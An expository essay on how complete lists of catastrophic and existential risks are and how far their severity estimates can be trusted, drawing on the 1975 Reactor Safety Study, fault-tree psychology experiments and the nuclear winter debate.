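# How complete lists of catastrophic and existential risks are, and how far their severity estimates can be trusted

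## What a list of catastrophic risks claims

A catalogue of catastrophic risks is a published list of hazards that could seriously harm people worldwide, often with an estimate beside each entry. Philosophers, scientists, government departments and expert commissions all compile them. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked the sudden ways humanity might end, placing the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and natural disease and asteroid impact well below both. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk.

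A list of catastrophic risks is meant to show which hazards matter and, where it includes numbers, how much each one matters. It can include every important hazard but give poor estimates for all of them, or give good estimates for ten hazards but omit an important eleventh. Checking a list first requires defining a few terms that authors in this field use in different ways.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

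A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does serious harm to human wellbeing across the world. There is no agreed threshold for "serious". *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, sets it at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, according to a review by Seth Baum (2009). Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's 2018 classification requires at least a billion deaths, according to Goff (2025). A pandemic that killed 50 million people would meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second. Two lists can therefore differ in length even when their compilers agree about everything that might happen.

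An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition goes back to Bostrom's 2002 article and includes futures in which people survive, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The American act of 2022 excludes such futures. Its definition, reproduced in Roger Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, covers only an outcome "that would result in human extinction". Philosophers have not settled the definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves asks whether it should rest on lost potential or on lost expected value, and whether to apply it before or after the outcome is known. Suppose an event leaves a few survivors with almost no chance of rebuilding, and they rebuild anyway. The event was an existential catastrophe if judged by their chances at the time,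 but not if judged by what followed.

The reason for separating existential risks from the rest comes from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the 99 percent war, because the survivors of the smaller war could have descendants for another billion years. He thought most people would disagree. A reader who gives less weight to people not yet born can still use the category but has less reason to rank it above everything else. For a reader who accepts Parfit's view, the most important part of a severity estimate is the step from 99 to 100 percent, for which there are no past cases.

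### Hazard, likelihood and severity

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or a weapon. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use an ocean to explain how risk differs from hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. They also count awareness as a safeguard, and give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it wasn't risky to reach in for his letters, though anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

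Likelihood is the probability that the event happens in a stated period. The period matters because a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 9.5 percent over a century. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise regard estimates about artificial intelligence as uninformative without a time span. When a hazard has no track record, its probability expresses a degree of confidence, and Kaplan and Garrick give that confidence a scale by comparing it with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 means being as confident of it as of drawing one particular coupon, blindfolded, from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons.

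Severity is how much harm the event would cause if it happened. It includes the number of people affected and how badly each is harmed. Bostrom treated these separately in 2002, as scope and intensity.

### Risk as the answer to three questions

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years, as Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls, the committee gave up and suggested that authors each supply their own definition. Many use the product of probability and magnitude, which Baum calls the general definition. Kaplan and Garrick had proposed something larger in the first issue of the society's journal. For them a risk analysis answers three questions:

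- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each full answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by damage because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They preferred to say that "risk is probability and consequence". Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst, produces a curve that shows the chance of at least a given level of damage. Since nobody knows the frequencies exactly, they wanted a family of such curves, one for each degree of confidence. By that standard, a catalogue that gives a single percentage for each hazard omits most of the information.

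Critics of an American study of reactor accidents objected that the number of possible scenarios is infinite and every analysis is finite, so the danger may lie in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick, who defined risk as a list of scenarios, accepted this point about the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. The alternatives to reactors also have unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness by itself cannot count against one option. Their argument is correct, but the unlisted part may be larger for one option than another, and there is reason to expect more of it for a technology with little operating experience.

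Their remedy was to add a residual category, s_(N+1), at the bottom of the table for every scenario not otherwise included. TU Delft's current textbook *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this method. Bostrom's 2002 ranking has the same kind of entry, "Something unforeseen", which he placed above natural disease and asteroid impact. Some later catalogues give the residual category a numerical estimate.

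Where could such a number come from? Kaplan and Garrick's answer was Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. Let φ be the yearly frequency of unlisted scenarios and E the evidence that none has happened yet. Then

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

so the opinion held beforehand, p(φ), rises or falls according to how well each frequency fits the quiet record. A worked case shows how much the record can do. If such events come at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). For a rate of one per decade, a hundred quiet years have a chance of about 1 in 22,000, which all but rules that rate out. For a rate of one in 10,000 years the chance is 99 percent, and the quiet century leaves the earlier opinion almost where it was. Catalogues of existential risk deal mostly in rates of the latter sort.

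Two more facts weaken the evidence. Hazards from new technology did not exist during most of the years without a catastrophe, so in 2013 Bostrom took little comfort from humanity's long survival when considering human-made threats. People can also observe only a past that they survived, so they would find no extinctions in the record whatever the rate of extinction. As Kaplan and Garrick hoped, Bayes' theorem turns the complaint about missing scenarios into a well-defined question, but for the rarest and newest hazards the answer still depends mainly on the opinion held before seeing the evidence.

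### The total, and why overlaps matter

With a residual category in place, the total risk is the chance that at least one entry comes true:

total = P(s₁ or s₂ or … or s_N or s_(N+1))

If no event can fall under two entries, the total probability of a catastrophe is the sum of the listed probabilities plus the probability of an unlisted catastrophe. Kaplan and Garrick asked analysts to choose categories that don't overlap. Catalogues of hazards seldom meet this condition, because each hazard is a cause and a disaster can have several causes.

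Adding the probabilities in a catalogue of risks can count the same event twice. Suppose a catalogue gives engineered pandemics 3 percent and artificial intelligence 10 percent, and both estimates include the same 2 percentage points for a pathogen that somebody designs with the help of an AI system. The entries sum to 13 percent, but the true total is 11. Treating them as independent gives 12.7 percent, which is still too high because the entries overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem with outcomes rather than causes. They consider extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human control. Since one future can contain more than one of these, they use the probability that at least one occurs instead of adding or multiplying the separate probabilities.

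Dividing risk by hazard can also make the estimated total too low. Humanity might survive a nuclear war or a pandemic alone, but not a pandemic in the years after a nuclear war. Specialists who each estimate their own hazard, assuming the rest of the world is in good order, will leave out that combination even though both hazards are on the list.

How finely the compilers divide the categories also matters. A catalogue with the single entry "new technology" would omit very little but would not help anyone prepare. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) point out in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of finding scenarios produce different sets for the same problem. Kaplan's standard in 1997 was a set containing all the possible scenarios, or at least all the important ones. The reasonable standard for a catalogue is the weaker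 one, that it include every hazard that contributes materially to the total risk.

### Four faults

A catalogue can go wrong in four ways.

- An omitted hazard contributes materially to the total and has no entry. The rattlesnake in the mailbox is an example on a small scale.
- A wrongly included hazard has an entry although it could never have caused the harm. Some physicists feared that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which scientists now know to be impossible.
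- A known hazard can have an unnoticed mechanism: the entry is there, but its compilers are unaware of one of the ways in which it kills. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, looking for a contraceptive virus to control mice, made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. A list with an entry for engineered pathogens would have had the hazard, and might still have assumed that vaccines would hold.
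- A wrong number stands beside a hazard whose workings are well enough known. The data may be poor or the judgement biased, or the reasoning behind the figure may contain a mistake, which is called argument failure.

The atmospheric fire shows that a list can include a risk wrongly without anyone having made a mistake. Bostrom still counts it as a real risk in 1945, because people had to decide based on what they knew then. Such an entry takes up attention and makes the total too high until someone does the physics that rules it out. An omission makes the total too low unless the residual for unlisted risks happens to be large enough to make up for it, and even then no one knows what to prepare for. When a listed risk has a mechanism no one has noticed, the error is harder to spot from outside, because the list looks complete and only the severity is wrong.

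Some hazards are left off a list deliberately. In 2002 Bostrom considered supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and several other hazards and left them out as too unlikely to end humanity. That is a judgement about probability, so it should be tested in the same way as a numerical estimate. He also noted that these hazards do not belong under "Something unforeseen", because he had foreseen them, so whatever risk they carry appears nowhere in his list. One such exclusion may not matter, but many small ones could add up to a risk that does.

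### Likelihood times severity

Lists of existential risks often give one figure for each hazard, the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe. This figure is the product of two probabilities.

P(existential catastrophe from X) = P(X happens) × P(the outcome is terminal, given that X happens)

"Terminal" here means extinction or permanent loss of prospects. The second factor expresses severity as the probability that an event is terminal if it happens. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by damage does not invalidate this product, because the product is the probability of one definite outcome. But it still loses the same information. An event with a 10 percent chance of happening this century and a 1 percent chance of being terminal gives 1 in 1,000, as does an event with a 1 percent chance of happening and a 10 percent chance of being terminal.

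The two risks require quite different evidence. An event with a 10 percent chance per century has probably happened before, or nearly happened, and historians can count the cases. The 1 percent chance that it leads to extinction or permanent collapse is more doubtful. Estimating it requires an account of how the disaster reaches the last scattered populations, or why the survivors never rebuild, and deaths in past disasters are little help in explaining either. For the rarer event, the first question is whether it happens at all. History may hold no example, so researchers turn to geological traces or physical theory. The remedies differ too. Food reserves make a famine less likely to be terminal but don't prevent the war that causes it.

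The probability and severity estimates have to refer to the same event. Bostrom thought an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be an existential risk, but he did not regard a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as one. Multiplying the chance of any nuclear war by the severity of the largest therefore gives too high a figure. Errors in the two estimates also compound. If each could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, their product could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percent.

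Sienicki and Sienicki use the same product for catastrophes that involve AI, and add a second term for existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. People who catalogue only sudden events set that term to zero, usually without saying so.

Different cases can test different claims in a list of catastrophic risks. Once machines have run for some years, their accidents show whether an engineering study listed the right accident sequences. Scientists can use craters and ash to count how often impacts and eruptions have happened, including those that a catalogue left out. A hazard that scientists recognised late shows what earlier lists lacked, and a disaster soon after a government publishes its risk register tests both the entry and its severity estimate. Surveys of experts mostly compare opinions with other opinions, and can test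 accuracy only on questions that events settle soon. No such test exists for the probability that a catastrophe is terminal, so the only way to check that estimate is to examine the reasoning behind it.

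## The Reactor Safety Study and the missing branches of fault trees

Nuclear power offers a rare test of a list of disaster scenarios, because engineers published their estimates in 1975 and reactors have run ever since. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Rasmussen and the commission's Saul Levine directed the work, which took three years and $3 million, according to a history by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called by its report number, WASH-1400, in 1975.

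The most important accident was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts and may release radioactive material. No commercial light-water reactor, the common type cooled by ordinary water, had ever had one. Rasmussen's team therefore broke the accident down into smaller failures, for which they had data or at least expert judgment, and calculated the probability of a core melt from the probabilities of those failures.

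### How the trees work

An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from a failure and traces its causes backward through AND and OR gates. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

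Here is a small fault tree with invented numbers. A reactor loses outside electricity and needs at least one of its two diesel generators to keep the cooling pumps running.

- Outside power fails once in ten years: 0.1 per year.
- Each diesel fails to start 3 times in 100, so both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 (an AND gate).
- Nobody restores power before the fuel overheats: 0.2.

Core melt frequency = 0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.2 = 0.000018 per year, or about 1 in 56,000.

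Now suppose an engineer notices that both diesels stand in the same basement, and that the storm that cuts the power also floods the basement 2 times in 1,000. The flood joins the tree through an OR gate, and the chance of losing both diesels rises to about 0.0009 + 0.002 = 0.0029. The core melt frequency becomes 0.000058 per year, or about 1 in 17,000. Every number entered in the original tree was correct, but omitting the flood made its estimate too low by a factor of more than three.

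The trees for a real reactor contain billions of possible paths, so Rasmussen's team had to choose the few that seemed to matter. They studied two reactors in detail, one of each main light-water type, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, uncertain by a factor of five.

### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and the study a substantial advance, but they could not tell whether its core melt estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators little credit for improvising during an accident, which raised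 the estimate, but had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once, which lowered it. The group was certain only that the study's error bounds, a factor of five, were too narrow, though it had no better figure.

Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop or slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. For one rod it was 1 in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the answer is that number cubed, or 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

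√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given roughly 10⁻⁶, a thousand times more. There was no engineering reason to choose one average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate from experience. The system that inserts the rods had failed during a test of an American-designed reactor in Germany. This was one such failure in 659 reactor-years, and a failure would last perhaps two weeks before a monthly test revealed it. That implied a probability of about 6 in 100,000 that the system would fail when needed, four to five times the study's figure.

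For completeness, Lewis and colleagues asked only that analysts show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk, as the flooded basement would. No sequence discovered between 1975 and 1978 had done so, but some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. Some thought unidentified sequences might at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could know even this for a machine as complex as a reactor.

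The group was also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as Rasmussen's team had concluded. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already disabled several safety systems by damaging their shared cables.

Part of the nuclear industry thought the study's risk estimates were too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average risk was too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The NRC agreed with the Lewis Committee on the main points. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said, in a passage quoted by the campaign group WISE International, that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

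### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. A misleading reading from another instrument made them think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

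The study included most of the events in the Three Mile Island accident, so the hazard was known, but its mechanism had gone unnoticed. The fault tree for sudden shutdowns, or transients, had a branch for a relief valve that fails to close again, and Rasmussen's team had named transients, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The trees did not include a crew misreading the situation and turning down equipment that was working. Rasmussen's team had modelled operators mainly as people who might omit a step or leave a valve in the wrong position. The study had also examined a reactor from another manufacturer, in which a loss of feedwater was less likely to open the relief valve.

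Lewis and colleagues reasoned that if the study had missed important accident sequences, early signs of them should have begun to appear, and that any such signs had so far escaped recognition. Evidence that the list was incomplete already existed, but they did not have it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The fuel survived because the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the open valve in about twenty minutes.

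After the accident, the nuclear industry took up risk assessment of this kind, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Three Mile Island was the kind of disaster the handbook warns about in particular, one that grows out of several common and nearly harmless events.

### The car that would not start

Lewis's group had to judge how much a fault tree left out by looking at the tree itself. In the same year, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested in *Fault Trees* how well people do this with a more familiar problem, a car that fails to start. Their full tree had six named branches, each with more detailed causes under it, and a seventh for all other problems. College students imagined 100 such failures and said how many belonged to each branch. Other students did the same with a tree from which the experimenters had removed three of the named branches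 without telling them.

A cause removed from the tree still stops cars, so its cases should move to "all other problems" and the remaining branches should keep their original shares. The table gives the average answers in percent.

| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and other engine problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
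| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct share for "all other" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Removing the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should have led the students to move 39 percentage points to "all other problems", but they moved about 6. With the other three branches removed, they moved 15 of the 53 points they should have. They assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still listed.

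Students may know little about cars, so Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the test with experienced garage mechanics. The mechanics did better, but their "all other" category still grew only about half as much as it should have. Asking people to consider how complete the tree was helped only partly. When the experimenters split one branch into two, people gave the two together more weight than they had given the single branch.

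This result does not transfer directly to the Reactor Safety Study, because experts gave opinions on single steps and Rasmussen's team calculated the rest, including the probability of a core melt. But the claim that the discarded sequences added up to very little was a judgement about an "all other" branch. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt it, but noted that they had not checked it independently.

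### Support theory and the unpacking effect

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. On their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

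P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A is a lump that consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

because naming the parts brings to mind possibilities that the lump leaves out, or makes them more vivid. This is the unpacking effect. Naming the parts of A raises its judged probability, and naming the parts of its rival B lowers it.

In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated how likely various causes of death were among Americans. Those asked about natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58 percent. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. Splitting up unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32 to 53 percent. The effect was weaker when people estimated frequencies, such as the number of deaths in a population, than when they gave a probability for a single case.

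The car experiment can serve as a check on the formula if the percentages from the full tree are used as measures of support. Battery, fuel system and other engine problems then have a combined support of 53.3. In the shortened tree, "all other problems" received 14 percent, which implies a support of only 8.7, although the causes it covered had a combined support of 46.8 in the full tree, where most of them had their own branches. With that one adjustment, the formula gives the three remaining branches 42.6, 31.1 and 12.3 percent, close to the students' 43.2, 30.9 and 11.6. The formula fits the other shortened tree less well, because ignition gained more than its proportional share.

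Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1995) described a woman with abdominal pain to physicians and asked for the probability of each diagnosis. When the list named two diagnoses, physicians gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 percent. When it named three more, physicians gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent.

Support theory does not settle why people assign too little probability to the causes a fault tree leaves out. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations by varying how credible the tree's source seemed and by having people separately list causes of the fault.

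- Availability: people cannot easily think of causes that nobody has shown them.
- Ambiguity: people assign a missing cause to a branch that is still there, for example by counting an ignition fault as an engine problem.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the cause is availability, people compiling a list should search for missing hazards before they estimate the residual category. If it is ambiguity, the categories need sharper definitions, and the students' error was smaller than it looked, because they had counted some of the seemingly missing probability under other categories. If it is credibility, an official list could mislead readers more than an amateur one with the same gaps.

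Unpacking is not a reliable correction either. In the study of deaths, the separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes added up to 126 percent, so the more detailed answers were too high overall. Naming parts can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", because the named examples were atypical and drew attention away from the common ones. A catalogue that names five exotic hazards could therefore lower its readers' estimate of the total risk. The answer formats of surveys on human extinction have the same problem.

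### Predicted and observed accidents

By 2011 the world's power reactors had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 0.7 core melts would be expected in that time. Three accidents had melted cores at large power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If accidents come at random, the chance of three or more at that rate is about 4 percent. By the mid-2020s the total had reached about 20,000 reactor-years with no further accidents of this kind, which raised the chance to about 8 percent.

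The count alone therefore does not refute the 1975 estimate. The estimate's factor-of-five range extended up to 1 in 4,000, which would have produced between three and four accidents by 2011. The record fits the upper part of that range much better than the middle. It fits the industry's reply to Lewis worst, because a twelfth of the study's average risk would imply at most a tenth of an accident.

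Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, which brings the count of melted cores to five. The three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent events, because the same tsunami flooded the site and knocked out most of its emergency power. An analyst who multiplied the separate failure probabilities of those reactors and their generators would have made the same error as in the tree with the two diesels. The accident also began with an earthquake, one of the starting events that Lewis and colleagues thought the study had dismissed too easily.

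Nuclear engineers object to pooling all these reactors. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that could gain power as it lost cooling water, and it had no Western-style containment building. Operators and regulators changed equipment and training after each accident, so a reactor in 2020 differs from one in 1978, even at the same site. Rasmussen's estimate concerned American light-water reactors, which have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the rate he predicted, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was a little over one in five.

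The objection is right about Chernobyl, but it also weakens the prediction. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors and extended the results to 98 others without widening the error bounds. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the study's boiling-water reactor had an automatic pump shutdown that made one type of core melt ten times less likely, and that many reactors in 1975 lacked it. Reactors that differ too much for their accidents to be counted together also differ too much to share one calculated rate. If analysts remove a reactor type from the count after each accident, no accident can be evidence against their prediction.

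The problem is harder for new designs, some of which have calculated core melt frequencies below 1 in a million per year. At 1 in a million, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one core melt every 2,500 years on average, which is too long to wait to check the figure. An unlisted accident sequence with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year would then be ten times as likely as all the listed ones together.

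### How regulators treat incompleteness

Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees even where data are poor, because the trees show how accidents develop. They said that in such cases analysts should give bounds and state the limits of their knowledge, and should not be pressed to put a number on everything. The NRC has largely followed this advice and now bases its decisions on engineering judgement as well as calculated probabilities.

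The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty, first issued in 2009, treats completeness as a problem separate from uncertain data and uncertain models. When an omission is known, such as earthquakes or periods when the reactor is shut down, the analyst can extend the trees or show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that the missing part is small. For sequences that nobody has thought of, the guidance relies on measures that work whatever the cause: several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, safety margins beyond what the calculation requires, and continued monitoring of the plant's performance.

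After Fukushima, the NRC went further and ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power, whatever the cause. It made the requirement a permanent rule in 2019. Operators now keep portable pumps and generators protected from floods and earthquakes, and can get more equipment from off site. Plants can make these preparations without estimating the probability of the residual category.

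## Nuclear winter and the disputed severity of nuclear war

Nuclear war has appeared on lists of catastrophes since 1945, but nobody who compiled one before 1982 knew about nuclear winter, which may be its deadliest effect. Smoke from burning cities could rise above the weather, spread around the world and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Scientists' estimates of how many people this would kill range from almost none to most of humanity, so the severity rating for nuclear war on any list depends heavily on which estimate its compilers believed.

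### Why nobody counted the smoke

The American Institute of Physics history *Wintry Doom* (2022) traces worries about the bomb's effect on the environment to the 1950s. Physics Today's *Nuclear winter* lists studies by the Hudson Institute in 1965 and the RAND Corporation in 1966 of the atmosphere after a nuclear war. In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences expected dust from the explosions to have little effect on climate. It worried more about the ozone layer, because nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone.

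None of this work dealt properly with smoke, although people had known for decades that smoke from large forest fires could dim the sun thousands of miles downwind. *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*, in Physics Today, listed the known major effects as blast, fire, fallout and possibly ozone loss. Fire was on that list for the destruction it caused in the city where it burned. The sociologist Lynn Eden later documented that American war planners left even that destruction out of their damage calculations because they thought blast was easier to predict.

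The discovery came out of work on ozone. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had agreed to write about the atmosphere for an issue of the Swedish journal *Ambio* on the consequences of nuclear war. They found no great loss of ozone in the journal's war scenario. While working on the problem, they thought of the fires, and a quick calculation showed that the smoke could absorb much of the sunlight. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), they estimated that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred, but they did not say whether the ground would cool.

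Five American scientists worked that out the next year: Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known from their initials as TTAPS. Turco and others had built a computer model of a hazy atmosphere to study the extinction of the dinosaurs, which a 1980 paper had attributed to an asteroid. Pollack and Toon had worked with Sagan on how volcanic particles affect climate. This research on other disasters had given them the right tools, which specialists in nuclear weapons had little reason to develop.

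The ozone layer provides another example of a known hazard with an unnoticed mechanism. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Chemists later expected a loss of a few percent over many decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had already fallen by about 40 percent. The chemists had modelled reactions between gases but missed reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere and turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. Within about two years, measurements from the ground and from aircraft had confirmed chlorine as the cause. Scientists have no nuclear winter to measure, and they have argued about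 the hypothesis for more than forty years.

### From targets to famine

Estimating the death toll from a nuclear winter takes a long calculation. Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

- Targets: the number of warheads matters less than the number that hit cities, because a missile silo in a field has little around it to burn.
- Fuel burned: this depends on the area that catches fire and on how much wood, plastic, oil and other fuel each square metre holds.
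- Soot produced: soot is the black part of smoke and absorbs sunlight. Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, thought that fires in a large war could produce more than 100 Tg of black smoke.
- Lofting: rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has no rain. Sunlight also heats black soot, and the warmed air carries it higher.
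- Lifetime: the usual measure is the e-folding time, in which the amount of soot falls to about 37 percent. Michael Mills and colleagues calculated 8.7 years in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies.
- Cooling: less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures fall, and less water evaporates, so less rain falls too.
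- Crop loss: cold shortens the growing season, and crops may not ripen.
- Famine deaths: these depend on how much food countries have stored, whether they go on trading and whether people eat the grain that now feeds animals.

The amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of the early steps. The table uses invented numbers, with each low value half the middle one and each high value double it.

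| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads that hit cities | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Area burned by each (square km) | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Fuel burned per square metre (kg) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel (g) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Share that reaches the stratosphere | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) | 0.19 | 6 | 192 |

Every row looks like a modest disagreement, but the highest total is 1,024 times the lowest. If the errors were independent, some would be too high and others too low, and they would partly cancel. The typical error in the total would then be a factor of

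2^√5 ≈ 4.7

in either direction, instead of 2⁵ = 32. If each step were uncertain by a factor of three, the figure would be 3^√5, or about 12.

The errors are correlated, however. A densely built city holds more fuel per square metre and burns hotter, which sends more of the smoke to high altitude. A researcher who assumes too little fuel will therefore probably also underestimate how much of the smoke rises that high. The later steps also depart from simple multiplication. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, compared soot injections of 12 and 24 Tg in a Canadian climate model. Doubling the soot more than tripled the cooling six to fifteen years later, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C, because a thicker cloud absorbs more heat and rises higher.

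### Winter or autumn

The estimated toll of nuclear war was enormous even before anyone had worked out the climate effects. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), a Sunday magazine article, cited a World Health Organization study in which a global nuclear war killed 1.1 billion people outright and seriously injured another 1.1 billion.

The TTAPS group added cold and darkness to the predicted effects of nuclear war. They simulated many wars, using a model of a single column of air over the middle of a continent, with no ocean to supply heat. In their main case, with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons dropped on city centres produced months of freezing temperatures on land. A single column cannot represent winds, coasts or gaps in the smoke, so the model exaggerated the cooling over much of the world.

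Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider made this criticism in *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986). They used a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere in which the oceans released heat and rain removed some of the smoke. The model produced much milder cooling, more like a sudden autumn than a winter, and they considered human extinction from it extremely improbable. Newspapers often treated this as a refutation. But wheat and rice can fail without a frost, and Thompson and Schneider still thought that the indirect effects of a large war, including damage to farming, could threaten more people worldwide than the explosions.

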